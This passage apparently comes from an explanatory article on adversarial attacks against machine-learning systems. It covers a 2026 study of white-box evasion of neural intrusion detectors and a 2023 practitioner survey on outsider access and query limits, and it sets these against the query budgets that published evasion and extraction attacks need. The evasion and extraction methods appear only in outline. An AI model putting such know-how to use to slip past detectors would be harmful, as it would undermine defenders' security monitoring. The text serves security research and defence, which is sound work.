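Even so, the 2026 study tests a white-box attacker, because the researchers reason that a detector that withstands one should do even better in practice. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks with one to five hidden layers, using between 12 and 123 features of network traffic. The best combination had one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. With the largest changes tested, fewer than 30% of attacks on this network succeeded, compared with more than 50% on deeper ReLU networks that used all the features, even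 though the deeper networks had received adversarial training.

elShehaby and Matrawy say ReLU has an advantage because it makes many gradients zero. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had also made their gradients useless. The 2026 study considers only attacks that use the target's own gradients, so it doesn't test transfer attacks or the blind changes that its authors think real attackers use. The small network may be harder to evade, but these tests can't show whether it is really robust or its gradients are just difficult to use.

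Attackers can sometimes test an intrusion detector even when they can't query it directly. An intruder may notice whether a connection keeps working or suddenly stops, which gives a rough indication of whether it was detected. If the detector is a commercial product, an attacker may be able to buy it and practise on it, as Cutwail's operators apparently practised on SpamAssassin. Intrusion detection is still one of the better cases for secrecy, because each real attempt risks alerting the defender and the attacker gets far less feedback than a chatbot user does.

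### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access. They recruited unpaid participants through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts between April and July 2023. Each participant answered for one project.

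| What outsiders might reach | Accessible to outsiders | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs to the model in use | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, at least partly because some participants skipped questions. The most common combination, at 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the results but kept the model and training data private. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the outputs.

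Only 4.1% of participants described a system that gave outsiders what they would need for white-box evasion. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. Most participants were therefore already withholding their models, and the more important difference between them was whether outsiders could send queries.

Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published attacks need, using earlier surveys of the research.

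| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Black-box evasion attacks that need this many | Model extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | n/a | n/a |

Most participants who allowed queries allowed either very few or an unlimited number, while most of the published attacks need a number in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to be too generous to the attacker. But those attacks are still relevant, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit, and about 24% of participants (the sum of the last three rows) allowed at least 1,000.

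Attack methods have also improved since 2023. DPAttack often needs no more than 50 queries against an ordinary image classifier, so a limit of just under 100 may protect less than it seemed to. But some participants in this group allowed fewer than ten queries, which would stop most query attacks.

Just over half of the participants used between 10 and 1,000 features, far fewer than a large colour image has. With 100 features, an attacker using finite differences would need only 200 queries per gradient if the model returned precise scores. Experiments on images could therefore overstate how many queries it takes to attack many business systems. Grosse and colleagues considered asking whether companies hide confidence scores, but dropped the question because it didn't apply to all kinds of AI, so it's unclear how many of these systems would allow such an attack.

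The 4.1% figure for white-box evasion may also understate what attackers can learn. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) started with someone else's model and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a substitute for the company's model, although the further training might make the two behave differently.

Participants who knew more about AI security didn't report significantly different access from the others. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model, the application or the industry may determine what a company reveals. This fits the companies' own disclosures, which seemed to depend on commercial reasons at least as much as on security. An earlier survey by Siva Kumar and colleagues, which Raff and colleagues cite, also found that companies paid little attention to these attacks. Only 6 of the 28 companies surveyed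 were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but that figure assumes a random sample, and participants chose to take part. More than three-quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Only about half had models in production, so some of the others may have been describing plans. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about companies that build on another company's language model.

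Practitioners can report only the access and attacks they know about. Their answers wouldn't include a forgotten test server, a leaked copy of the model, or a successful attack that nobody noticed. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale of 1 to 100. The answers averaged about 50, roughly half fell between 25 and 75, and the researchers considered them too uninformative to analyse.
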